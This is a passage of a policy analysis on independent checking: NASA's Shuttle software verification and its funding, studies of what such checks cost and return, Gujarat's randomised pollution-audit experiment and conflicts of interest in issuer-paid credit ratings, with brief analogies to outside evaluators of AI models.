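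Orr lists no flown errors of this kind discovered after flights resumed in September 1988. This may still be consistent with the committee's count of 12, because Orr's list covers only errors within the primary software. The outside checkers may have found theirs in the backup software, the connection between the two programs, the engine software or updates that had not yet flown. But Orr's list does show that the developers could find fatal errors in their own work, especially in the two years after Challenger, when NASA and its contractors were searching hard for them.

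It is impossible to know how many of the 12 errors would have reached a flight, because nobody ran the same software through the same process without independent verification and validation (IV&V). The outside checkers worked alongside the developers from the beginning of each update, so they may have reported some errors that later tests would have caught anyway.

The count could also understate the benefit, because errors that developers avoid never appear in discrepancy reports. Developers and NASA staff told the committee that they had found or avoided other errors through their regular contact with the checkers. The National Research Council's *Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) reports that Air Force officials believed developers worked more carefully when they knew a capable outside team would examine the result.

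There is also no figure for how many dangerous errors the outside checkers missed, so we can't calculate their chance of finding a real danger (d in the earlier formula) from the 12 they found. NASA's later estimates of risk don't settle the question either. Orr cites estimates that a software error had a 1 in 600 chance of causing a fatal accident during the first launch and a 1 in 4,400 chance by one of the last flights, but over those 30 years the developers also fixed many errors and gained much better testing equipment.

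### Was it worth $3.2 million?

The committee thought nobody could accurately estimate the risk of a software accident, so it compared the cost of IV&V with the possible loss. Endeavour, the Shuttle that replaced Challenger, had cost about $2 billion. At that price, the contract would have paid for itself if it lowered the chance of losing a Shuttle by 1 in 625 each year, even without counting the lives of the crew or the cost of grounding the other Shuttles.

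That standard is easy to meet, but the same reasoning would justify almost any cheap safety measure. The programme office's better argument was that NASA could reduce risk more by spending the money on something else. The committee considered two alternatives, a new programming tool and an expanded quality programme at the Johnson Space Center, and judged both less important. It gave no figures for this comparison, so its conclusion rests on the members' expert judgement.

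Committee members also disputed the idea that mature software needs less checking. NASA was still updating the code about once a year, and the two latest updates had changed 60,000 lines, about a tenth of the total. Many of the people who wrote the code were also leaving for newer projects.

### Why outsiders helped

The National Research Council gave four reasons why the Shuttle benefited from outside checkers:

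1. They had a broader view. Each developer had an incentive to consider only its own software, while the checkers had instructions to look across all of it. The errors between the primary and backup programs are the clearest evidence for this.

2. They kept watch on the quality of the process. NASA relied on the developers to check their own work, and over the years those checks could become less thorough without anyone noticing.

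3. They preserved expertise. IBM estimated that a new employee needed at least two years to understand the flight software adequately. The Intermetrics team averaged almost seven years of experience with Shuttle systems and about 15 with aviation electronics and software.

4. They were less exposed to bias and peer pressure. The committee admired the teamwork among NASA and its contractors but worried that people might keep doubts to themselves to protect their organisation or to avoid holding up the work. Once somebody had proposed a solution, especially a customer, others might also stop looking for a better one.

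The first reason is strong, but it depends more on what the checkers were told to do than on who employed them. IBM could not easily have checked Rockwell's software, but a NASA team with enough skill could have checked both companies' software. The value of extra expertise also has little to do with independence. IBM had 153 people working on the software, with an average of 13 years' experience, and could presumably have assigned more of them to checking it.

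Peer pressure is the reason for outside checks that most directly requires independence, but the committee had the least evidence for it. The committee found no case of anyone suppressing a concern. It also acknowledged that the outside checkers belonged to the wider Shuttle team and could feel some of the same pressure. Such pressure may leave no written record, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that it was absent.

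IBM, Rockwell and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the engine software, all objected to the National Research Council committee's conclusion that the process was inadequate without IV&V. Each thought the evidence did not support that conclusion for its own part of the work. In notes published with its report, *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), the committee replied that it had judged the process as a whole, and it called the objectors' attitude "parochial". Their reaction was consistent with the committee's argument that no developer was responsible for the complete system.

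### A more independent office without the expertise

The committee also considered whether NASA could do the checks itself for less money. A safety and quality office at the Johnson Space Center had offered to take over part of the work. Its staff would have confirmed that the developers followed their procedures but would not have examined the software. The committee did not regard this as a replacement for the independent checks, because a developer can follow every procedure and still write a dangerous program.

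NASA could instead have moved all the work to its headquarters safety office. This would probably have given the checkers more managerial independence, since the office was outside the Shuttle programme. But committee members learned that neither safety office had the staff, expertise or tools. NASA would have had to hire people and buy or build testing software, so the committee doubted that the move would save any money. Nobody would have done the work properly for an unknown period, either. The committee advised NASA not to move IV&V unless it kept the existing team in place until the new one had comparable expertise.

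An AI regulator could face the same choice. If it replaced experienced evaluators who had some ties to a company with independent newcomers who could not operate the model well, its reports might be freer from pressure but miss more dangers. The NRC proposed running both teams until the new one was ready, which costs more at first.

NASA accepted the main recommendation of the National Research Council committee and made independent verification and validation a permanent part of the Shuttle programme. In its final report, the committee judged that the checkers had "good technical independence but little managerial or financial independence". The programme office funded and directed their work. The NASA board that controlled software changes limited their ability to pursue problems by deciding which functions they could investigate.

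In May 1992, Endeavour's crew was trying to reach a stranded satellite when the software that calculated the engine firings failed to produce an answer. It was comparing very precise figures for the Shuttle's position and speed with limits stored less precisely. NASA nearly abandoned the rescue before staff on the ground sent up a usable value. The committee cited this error, in a function that NASA did not classify as critical, as a reason to let the independent checkers examine more of the software. It also recommended moving responsibility for independent verification and validation out of the Shuttle programme.

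Intermetrics found serious errors even though the office it checked controlled its funding. For finding errors, technical independence, skill and full access to the code seem to have mattered more than financial independence. But without financial independence, Intermetrics came within months of losing its contract, even though the programme office had praised its work.

The Shuttle case is also a fairly weak test of what happens when a checker's findings are unwelcome. The programme office wanted to save money, but unlike a company with a product to sell, it had no reason to prefer a favourable report to an accurate one.

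### The permanent programme in Fairmont

While the programme office was trying to end the Shuttle contract, Congress was funding a permanent IV&V facility. A 1991 law required NASA to provide $10 million for the facility, to be run with West Virginia University, and NASA completed the building in Fairmont, West Virginia, in 1994. The work there grew to cover other missions, including the International Space Station and the James Webb Space Telescope.

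NASA's Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) programme is part of the agency but separate from the projects it checks. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), NASA's chief engineer identified the software that was most likely to fail and whose failure would have the worst consequences. A board chaired by the agency's safety chief then recommended which projects to check, and the programme paid for the checks from its own budget. A project manager could no longer end the checks simply by cancelling a contract, as the Shuttle office had tried to do.

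This arrangement gives less protection against pressure from NASA's leaders, because NASA both launches the missions and employs or hires the checkers. The closest equivalent at an AI company would be a safety team with its own budget that did not report to the people building the model. Its evaluations would still be in-house, but the evaluators would face less pressure.

Working outside the projects also meant that the checkers did not always know which projects existed. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Independent Verification and Validation of Software* (2003) reported that NASA had never given the Fairmont staff a complete list of its software projects. The staff had tried to make their own by contacting NASA centres and searching the agency's websites, but their list was incomplete. NASA's contract with the California Institute of Technology, which runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory,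 did not require the laboratory to follow the IV&V policy.

One of the projects that had not been assessed was a $72 million laboratory for experiments on the space station. After the auditors raised this, its managers concluded that it needed IV&V. NASA agreed to add the missing requirement to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's next contract.

By 2014 the main problem was money. NASA identified 17 projects that needed independent verification and validation that year but could pay for only 13, and four of those 13 depended on an extra $7.8 million from Congress. The projects left without funding had to accept the risk or find another way to reduce it.

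About a third of the programme's $37.5 million in spending for 2013 went on running its facilities and administration. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that NASA had spent $82.8 million over 20 years on running costs for the Fairmont building. The university's research corporation owned the building and, under the original grant, should have paid those costs. NASA even paid $993,000 to replace the roof. The auditors estimated that cheaper arrangements could free up as much as $9.7 million over four years for checking software.

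In 2009 NASA identified the software for a communications satellite called TDRS-K as a candidate for independent verification and validation (IV&V), but there was not enough money for it. The project arranged some extra checks by people who had not developed the software but who lacked managerial and financial independence. After launch, the software let interference from a sensor disrupt the satellite's move to its proper orbit, and controllers had to send up a correction.

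The IV&V programme had listed reaching orbit as a high-risk function and could have examined the software involved, but the auditors did not claim that it would have found the error. Neither this one failure without IV&V nor the Shuttle's 12 errors can establish how often the checks prevent failures. The satellite's successor, TDRS-L, was among the four projects that NASA could not fund in 2014.

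NASA (2019) announced another contract with the university's research corporation to support the facility. The contract was worth up to $24.9 million, according to West Virginia Explorer's *WVU, NASA partnership soars with $25 million contract*.

### Funding since 2025

In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the facility's funding from $43.3 million to $13.8 million for fiscal year 2026 (Beard, 2025, *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut*). This time the proposal was part of a much wider cut to NASA, not an attempt by a project to drop its checker. According to a follow-up by Beard, the agency described its plan for IV&V as part of an effort to consolidate its technical oversight. A cut of two-thirds would still have left many fewer people to check software.

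In January 2026, Congress rejected the deep cuts proposed for NASA as a whole and gave it $24.4 billion, close to its previous budget (Klotz, *NASA Wins Bipartisan Support In Fiscal 2026 Congressional Budget*). GAO reported that the agency had by then lost about 4,000 of its own employees, nearly 22%, in a single year.

The Fairmont facility has since grown. In August 2026 it swore in 51 new government employees, according to NASA's *For West Virginia Engineer, Home Is Where the Heart Is* (2026). In 2014 the whole programme had only 44, alongside 224 contractors. But the White House has requested another large cut to NASA's total budget, 23% in fiscal year 2027, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee has instead proposed keeping the budget level. The checkers no longer get their money from the projects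 they check, but their funding still depends on NASA's leaders, the White House and Congress.

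## Measuring what independent software checks add and cost

To judge whether IV&V deserves its budget, NASA and Congress need to know how similar software turns out without it. The Shuttle programme never made that comparison, but NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, a group at the Goddard Space Flight Center that tracked software projects, did so around 1981, with discouraging results.

### Two satellite projects with separate checkers

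Jerry Page worked for Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), which wrote much of Goddard's software. His *Methodology Evaluation* compares four CSC projects that supported satellites from the ground. Two had gone into operation about two years earlier without separate checkers. The other two, begun in October 1979, had a checking team that reviewed the requirements and design, ran its own tests and reported every problem but fixed none. Projects of this kind averaged 57,000 lines of new code and eight staff-years. The checking team averaged about one full-time person, and its work came to 16–18% of the development effort.

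The case for the checks was that errors cost more to fix the later they are found. Page's rule of thumb was that the cost doubles with each phase, from requirements through design, coding, system testing and acceptance testing (the customer's tests before taking over the software) to operation. The laboratory expected the checkers to find developers' mistakes sooner, not to prevent them. It used seven measures to evaluate the checks.

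| Measure | Hoped for | Projects with checkers | Earlier projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements errors, as a share of errors recorded from the start of coding | 50% lower | 84–90% lower | – |
| Design errors that involved several parts of the program | 50% lower | 26% and 23% of design errors | 23% and 18% |
| Cost of fixing an error once acceptance testing had begun (project average = 1) | 20–25% lower | 2.88 and 2.76 | 2.78 and 2.76 |
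| Share of development cost spent on system and acceptance testing | Below the usual 29% | 26.6% and 31.1% | Higher than both |
| Share of errors found after acceptance testing began | 50% lower | 15.6% and 17.5% | 18.2% and 23.0% |
| Errors in operation per 1,000 lines | Below the usual 0.5–0.6 | Above the usual rate | No worse than with checkers |
| Developers' cost per 1,000 lines | At most the usual 1.7 staff-months | 2.2 staff-months | – |

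Page rated the first measure a success, the next five as showing no real change, and the last a double minus. The laboratory's later paper, *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, also concludes that the checks did not help the process or improve the product in these cases.

The fall in requirements errors is too large to dismiss. The laboratory did not record errors during the design phase, so the fall probably means that the checkers cleared up ambiguous requirements before anyone wrote code, leaving developers with few late surprises about what the software was supposed to do. But the software was no more reliable in use. The operating figures for the projects with checkers covered only five or six months. Page expected little change after that, because developers typically made at least 95% of their corrections in the first six months.

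Together, the two projects with checkers cost about 85% more than the earlier two, but that figure probably exaggerates the cost of the checks. Page blamed the developers' low productivity partly on "some other problems", and the earlier projects seem to have been unusually cheap. Adding 16–18% for the checkers to the developers' 2.2 staff-months per 1,000 lines gives about 2.6, roughly 50% above the average for such projects.

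Page's figures suggest that the checks could hardly have paid for themselves on projects like these. System and acceptance testing took about 30% of the budget. If half of that went on fixing errors, and finding them during coding halved the cost of fixing them, the checks would have saved 7.5% of the development cost. Maintenance cost about another 15%. Even if the checks had made all maintenance unnecessary, the 22.5% saved would not have covered the checkers' cost of 16–18% plus the 10% that Page expected developers to spend dealing with the checkers.

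The experiment covered only four projects, and the ones that got checkers were not chosen at random. It was also the laboratory's first attempt at IV&V. Page admitted to many mistakes and thought a new method usually took about three tries to get right. The checkers came from outside the development team but still worked for CSC, in a different part of the company. They also needed the same overbooked computers as the developers, which added to the competition for computer time. For the NASA manager who oversaw both teams, the experiment was "a management headache".

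Page still thought that checks costing about 15% of development would be worth their cost on projects of at least about 10 to 12 staff-years. For spacecraft flight software, which has to be more reliable, Page put the threshold at 5 to 6 staff-years. These were informed guesses, since the experiment included no flight software projects.

### The Virginia Tech comparison

A later study, *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999), found much more benefit. NASA's Langley Research Center funded the study to test an IV&V method that the US Army had developed. In the autumn of 1995, two groups in Virginia Tech's computer science department built software from the same requirements, but only one group had an IV&V team. The researchers recorded when each group found its faults and how long the repairs took, then tested how well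 the finished systems worked.

*Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) reports that the group with independent checkers found errors a full phase earlier and removed them with half the effort. Its documentation was better and its work varied less. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) reports that the group's system was also "substantially more robust", the improvement Page had looked for and not found.

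Using the same requirements removes one weakness of the satellite comparison, in which each project built something different. But Virginia Tech had only one group of each kind, so even if a statistical test on many faults shows that the groups differed, the difference could have come from better programmers in one group rather than from the checkers. *A Study and Project-Based Evaluation of the Software Engineering Evaluation System (SEES)* (1997) calls the work a "quasi-experiment" and describes it as a proof of concept for a more expensive true experiment.

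### How NASA arrived at a return of 83 to 1

In 2006 NASA's IV&V facility in Fairmont reported that its work had saved the agency $1.6 billion in one year, nearly a tenth of NASA's budget. Laurent Bossavit, in *Rocket science and big money*, reconstructs how the facility got this figure.

The facility assumed that a problem fixed in operation costs 200 times as much as one fixed at the requirements stage. Its checkers had found 794 serious problems at that stage, 490 in Shuttle software and 304 in science missions, so it multiplied 794 by 200 to get 158,800. It used smaller multipliers for problems found in later phases, which brought the total to 186,505. It divided this total by the 2,239 problems found in all phases and got 83. It then treated 83 as the return on each dollar and multiplied it by the $19 million it had spent on IV&V staff that year.

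But 83 is only the average number of times more expensive a late repair would be than an early one. A return also depends on what repairs cost. Suppose the checkers find n problems, an early repair costs f on average, a late one costs m times as much, and the checks themselves cost C. Then the saving per dollar spent on checks is

(m − 1) × (n·f / C)

With m = 83, this comes to about 83 only if the developers' total spending on early repairs, n·f, equals the checkers' budget. If the repairs cost a tenth as much as the checks, each dollar spent on checks would save about $8. The facility had counted problems and its own spending but not what developers spent on repairs, which Bossavit considers the fatal flaw in the calculation.

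The multiplier is doubtful too. NASA assumed that without IV&V every problem would have stayed hidden until the software was in use. If developers would have caught the requirements problems in the next phase, design, the late repairs would have cost only about 5 times as much as early ones, instead of 200 times. Making the same assumption for every phase brings the average multiplier below 3. Bossavit's point is that the multiplier depends heavily on which assumption is used, not that this one is more accurate than NASA's. Under Page's doubling rule, a requirements error costs 16 to 32 times as much to fix in operation.

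More cautious estimates are far below 83. *An approach to Return on Investment (ROI) for Independent Verification and Validation* (Hunt, 2012) cites a 2008 NASA study that found returns between 1.5 and 12 and no agreed way to calculate them. Hunt still thought IV&V was worth the cost, but noted that most analyses of its return assume nobody else would have found the defects before the software went into use.

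That assumption also affects claims about safety. In the mid-2000s the facility's acting director told SpaceNews that in six years its engineers had caught 248 flaws, each of which could have ended a mission. How many would have done so without the facility depends on how many the developers would have caught themselves.

### Errors in the launch-day software

In *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness*, Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues (1997) examined the work of Intermetrics, the Shuttle's outside checker, on the software that updated the Shuttle's flight settings on launch day. They identified 695 errors described in 100 of Intermetrics's reports and recorded the phase in which Intermetrics had found each one.

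The checkers found 170 errors in components that had gone through the usual phases, with requirements and designs they could read, and they caught 88% of these before coding. They found 525 errors in the components without the full set of documents, but caught only 25% of those before coding. Neal and colleagues concluded that IV&V had reduced the cost of the software over its lifetime, and that it worked best when it began at the start of a project.

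However, they had no cost data, so they took the savings from older studies, including one that put the cost of fixing an error in operation at 100 times the cost at the requirements stage. They also had no comparable software without IV&V, no severity ratings for the errors and no count of the errors developers had found themselves. The contrast between components is less informative than it looks, because checkers could not find errors in design documents that did not exist.

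The checkers found only 18 errors during the last phase of testing. Neal and colleagues took this as evidence that few were left by then, but the checkers could also have missed some. The study had no data on errors after the software went into use.

The study was also not fully independent. One of its authors worked for Intermetrics, the company whose checks it assessed. The company's former IV&V manager on the project, who had written many of the error reports, decided which phases the reports applied to. Neal and colleagues acknowledged most of the study's other limitations and called for studies designed at the start of a project.

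### Why the results differ

All of these studies suggest that separate checkers can find some problems earlier, especially in the requirements. They disagree about how much this is worth, partly because the software they considered was used for different lengths of time. Goddard's satellite projects usually lasted one to three years, and maintaining the software cost about 15% as much as developing it. Arthur and Nance assume that maintenance makes up 60–80% of a system's lifetime cost, which is at least one and a half times the cost of development. Preventing an error in such a system could save years of extra work.

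The timing of the checks also matters. Arthur and Nance cite a 1981 Air Force report in which IV&V recovered 20–28% of its cost when it began at the coding stage and 92–180% when it began with the requirements. An AI evaluator who receives a finished model shortly before release starts even later than the coding stage. AI evaluation has no close equivalent of a requirements review, because nobody writes down all of a model's abilities in advance. But an outsider could still examine a company's planned tests and safeguards early enough to change them.

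Skill and working relationships probably explain some of the difference too. The Intermetrics team had years of experience with the Shuttle, whereas Page's colleagues were trying IV&V for the first time. The National Research Council thought such checks were most valuable for the contact between checkers and developers. Page counted that contact as a cost, and the developers' costs rose to 30% above average instead of the expected 10%. Both could be right, because a developer gains from talking to a checker who understands the system but loses time explaining it to one who doesn't. Experience did not remove the difficulty entirely. *The Role of Independent V&V In Upstream Software Development Processes* (Easterbrook, 1996) still reported problems with communication and coordination in NASA's IV&V.

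The most important difference is the stakes. Page's measures gave an error that inconvenienced a satellite operator the same weight as one that might have lost the satellite. Equal weighting is reasonable for ground software, where most errors are a nuisance, but it would make little sense for the Shuttle or a frontier model, where the aim is to prevent rare but very serious harm. An AI evaluation could therefore be worth its price even if it never saved the company any money.

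### A second look or an independent one

Adding an independent team changes at least two things: someone checks the work again, and that person comes from outside. If most of the benefit comes from the extra check, a company could get it more cheaply by assigning more of its own staff.

How much a second check adds depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, analysed this mathematically. For any given fault, let a be the chance that the first team misses it and b the chance that the second does. Averaged over all faults, the chance that both miss one is

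average(a) × average(b) + covariance(a, b)

The covariance is positive when faults that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the other. Suppose a hypothetical program has 100 faults, 75 easy and 25 hard. If the first team finds 95% of the easy faults and 35% of the hard ones, it finds 80 in total and misses 20.

| Second check | Expected faults left |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| A team with the same strengths and weaknesses | about 11 |
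| A team that finds 80% of both easy and hard faults | 4 |

Either second team would find 80 faults if it worked alone. In this example, a second check removes about 9 of the remaining faults, and making that check different from the first removes another 7.

People in separate organisations can still make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later chaired the Shuttle software committee, published an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program to the same specification without communicating. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random test cases, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Several programs failed on the same case more often than they would have if the programmers' mistakes had been unrelated, and a few types of fault caused most of the shared failures. Programmers with similar training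 tend to misread a specification in the same way.

The participants in that experiment wrote programs rather than checking them, but reviewers with similar training could easily share blind spots too. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) applies the result to software written by AI agents and warns that an AI verifier may fail in the same ways as the AI that wrote the code. An outside evaluator that uses a company's own model to grade the company's tests would face a similar risk, even if its budget and managers were entirely separate.

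An outside checker may still be under less pressure from the developers' managers. Arthur and Nance cite surveys in which software professionals blamed failed projects on office politics, but the surveys did not compare projects with outside checkers to projects with only in-house ones.

The Virginia Tech study comes closest to such a comparison. Arthur and Nance report that both groups checked their work, but only one had independent checkers. Those checkers were also extra people with their own method, so the benefit could have come from the additional work or the method rather than their independence. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) studied 22 versions of the Shuttle's software, which both an outside contractor and the developers' own partly independent checkers had examined. They found further support for IV&V, but every version came from a process that already included a second check.

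A cleaner experiment would give an in-house team and an outside team the same software, tools and hours, then count the serious faults that only one team found. Such an experiment could also be run in a company. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, compared ways of inspecting code while professional developers were building a commercial product. An AI company could do much the same by giving both teams an identical model and computing budget. This would measure what outsiders find, but measuring the effect of financial independence would also require varying who hires and pays the checkers, which none of these software studies did.

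## Who picks and pays the inspector: pollution audits and credit ratings

In 2009 the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat let economists run an experiment that changed who hired and paid the auditors at about half of the participating factories. The auditors already worked for firms separate from the factories, so the experiment tested what independence adds beyond legal separation. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

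### Gujarat's old audit system

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants and has too few staff to inspect them all. In 1995 farmers sued the state over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The state's High Court responded by requiring the plants most likely to pollute to have a yearly audit. The auditor visited each plant in three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

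The court tried to limit conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But each plant still chose and paid its own auditor.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or $480 at the time. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, which means many auditors almost certainly reported measurements they had never taken. A plant had little reason to pay for accuracy, and an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more clients. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

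### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. Random assignment. The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.

2. A fixed fee from a central pool. The auditor received 45,000 rupees from money raised for the study, whatever the report contained. This covered the cost of proper measurements and left a small profit.

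3. Re-checks. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges audited only a more polluting class of plant, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked.

4. Pay for accuracy. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

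Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors of those plants did not know they might be re-checked, and the board never received the results. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both sets of rules.

### More honest reports and less pollution

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases. In the re-checks, 59% exceeded it. Auditors reported that 73% of plants were just within the limit (75% to 100% of it), but only 19% of the re-checks fell in that range.

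For all pollutants together, the researchers' estimates imply the following rates.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the re-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Gap (false reports of compliance) | 28.8% | 5.4% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The chance that an auditor both found a violation and reported it (d·r in the earlier formula) rose from roughly 35% to 86%.

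In 2010, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at the plants they were randomly assigned to, so better auditors do not explain the change. Missing reports are a more serious concern, because about three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year. But the share was similar in both groups, and adjusting for the kinds of plant that failed to file made little difference to the results on compliance.

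About six months after the last audits, the researchers took their own pollution readings at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% cut in emissions. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

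The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. These were also the plants the board was most likely to punish severely. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened the plant with closure or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% over the limit. More honest reporting seems to have changed plants' behaviour only where a bad report was likely to have serious consequences.

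The researchers tentatively estimate that the new rules cost $1,300 per plant, including equipment to cut pollution, and bring $7,300 in benefits. They warn that these estimates depend on strong assumptions.

### Why the experiment cannot isolate independence

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Testing them separately would have required many more plants. Only random assignment and pooled payment made the auditors more independent of the plants. The re-checks and the accuracy bonus gave auditors more reason to report accurately.

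The researchers also expected the parts to depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. Without re-checks, auditors paid a higher fee could skip the measurements and keep the extra money, or pass some of it back to the plant. An auditor assigned at random but paid very little could not afford to do the work.

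The evidence on individual parts of the new rules is weaker. Auditors under these rules reported more pollution from the beginning, before the accuracy bonus existed. When the bonus began, the pollution they reported rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. That comparison is over time, not between randomly chosen groups, so another change that year could be responsible. Audit firms also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after the colleges re-checked one of their clients there, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

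The evidence from Gujarat therefore does not prove that random assignment and pooled payment are enough. The state's own reform left out part of the package. The board approved the changes in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission, and it introduced random assignment and fixed fees only in 2015. As of 2019, according to 3ie, board officials still reviewed the reports and had not arranged repeat measurements on site. The reform also replaced the study's central fund with a fixed charge on the plants. Payment by the plants is less of a problem when they can't choose the auditor or change the fee.

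India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to TaxTMI, an Indian legal information site. But Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules do not mention conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid.

### When borrowers began to pay for credit ratings

Credit ratings provide evidence from a market where the evaluators are large, well-known companies. When a company borrows by selling bonds, rating agencies grade the risk that it will fail to repay, from AAA down to D. A better grade lets the company borrow more cheaply. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch do at least 95% of the corporate bond rating business, according to Penn State.

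Credit rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they began charging the companies that issue the bonds. One explanation, cited in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011), is that cheap photocopying let investors share ratings without paying for them.

Moody's began charging bond issuers instead of investors in 1970, but S&P didn't do so until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general change in the bond market can't easily explain why the difference disappeared, because it should have affected both agencies' ratings.

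S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars. The ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because the issuer probably paid higher fees or because its weaker credit gave it more to gain from a better rating.

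This resembles the sponsorship effect in drug trials, but higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, since S&P could have been too harsh before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same switch and reports that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors, and gave earlier warning. It attributes this to the contract with the issuer, which gives the agency more private information. Becker and Milbourn note that agencies consider private information from a company only if it pays them. An AI company's contract with an evaluator could likewise give the evaluator both better access to the model and a reason to please the company.

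The information explanation works less well for long relationships. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer ties to an agency got better ratings than similar companies but did not default less often. If their ratings were better because the agency had learned good news about them, they should have defaulted less.

Going back to charging investors would not necessarily make ratings more accurate. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared the big three agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Investors may also want generous ratings on bonds that pay high interest, because rules often limit how many risky bonds a bank or insurer can hold. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid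 Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade such bonds.

### The reputation defence

The rating agencies respond to the charge of bias by saying that their business depends on investors trusting them. If investors stopped believing S&P's ratings, issuers would have no reason to buy them. Becker and Milbourn quote S&P's claim that "reputation is more important than revenues" and a former Moody's executive who called the agency's track record its "bread and butter".

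Covitz and Harrison (2004) tested this defence in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*. If an agency delays a downgrade to please a client, the bond market has more time to anticipate it. Using about 2,000 rating changes and the prices of the bonds involved, Covitz and Harrison checked whether the market anticipated downgrades in the way it would if agencies were favouring their clients. They concluded that the agencies mainly acted to protect their reputations.

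But this protection may depend on how much future business a good reputation brings. Becker and Milbourn studied what happened as Fitch grew from less than a tenth of ratings in the typical industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007. In industries where Fitch gained more ground, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less informative. In one comparison, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safe. They were only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high. Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that competition reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting.

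Fitch did not enter industries at random, so some other difference between the industries could have affected the ratings. Becker and Milbourn ruled out several possibilities. For example, companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well where Fitch had a larger market share, so defaults had not become harder to predict there. Their finding is still a reason not to assume that more competition between AI evaluators would make them more careful, at least while AI companies choose among them.

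Damage to an agency's reputation also comes slowly when mistakes take years to appear. Agencies first rate many corporate bonds 10 or 20 years before the final repayment is due. By the time a rating proves wrong, the people who benefited from it may have left their jobs.

The worst failures were in securities that banks created by bundling mortgages and other debts. Over 30 years, 1.8% of corporate bonds that Moody's rated A defaulted, compared with 27.2% of the bundled securities with the same rating, according to research described in Treasury & Risk's *Big spenders rank higher* (2011). *Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan, 2016) states that ratings of such securities greatly understated the risk before July 2007. When the agencies began downgrading them in large numbers, investors rushed to sell, which helped set off the financial crisis.

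The Progressive Policy Institute, which defends charging issuers for ratings, replies that lower-rated mortgage securities did default more often than higher-rated ones, so the agencies could still rank risks. But the ranking was of limited use to an investor who had bought an A-rated security believing it was about as safe as an A-rated corporate bond.

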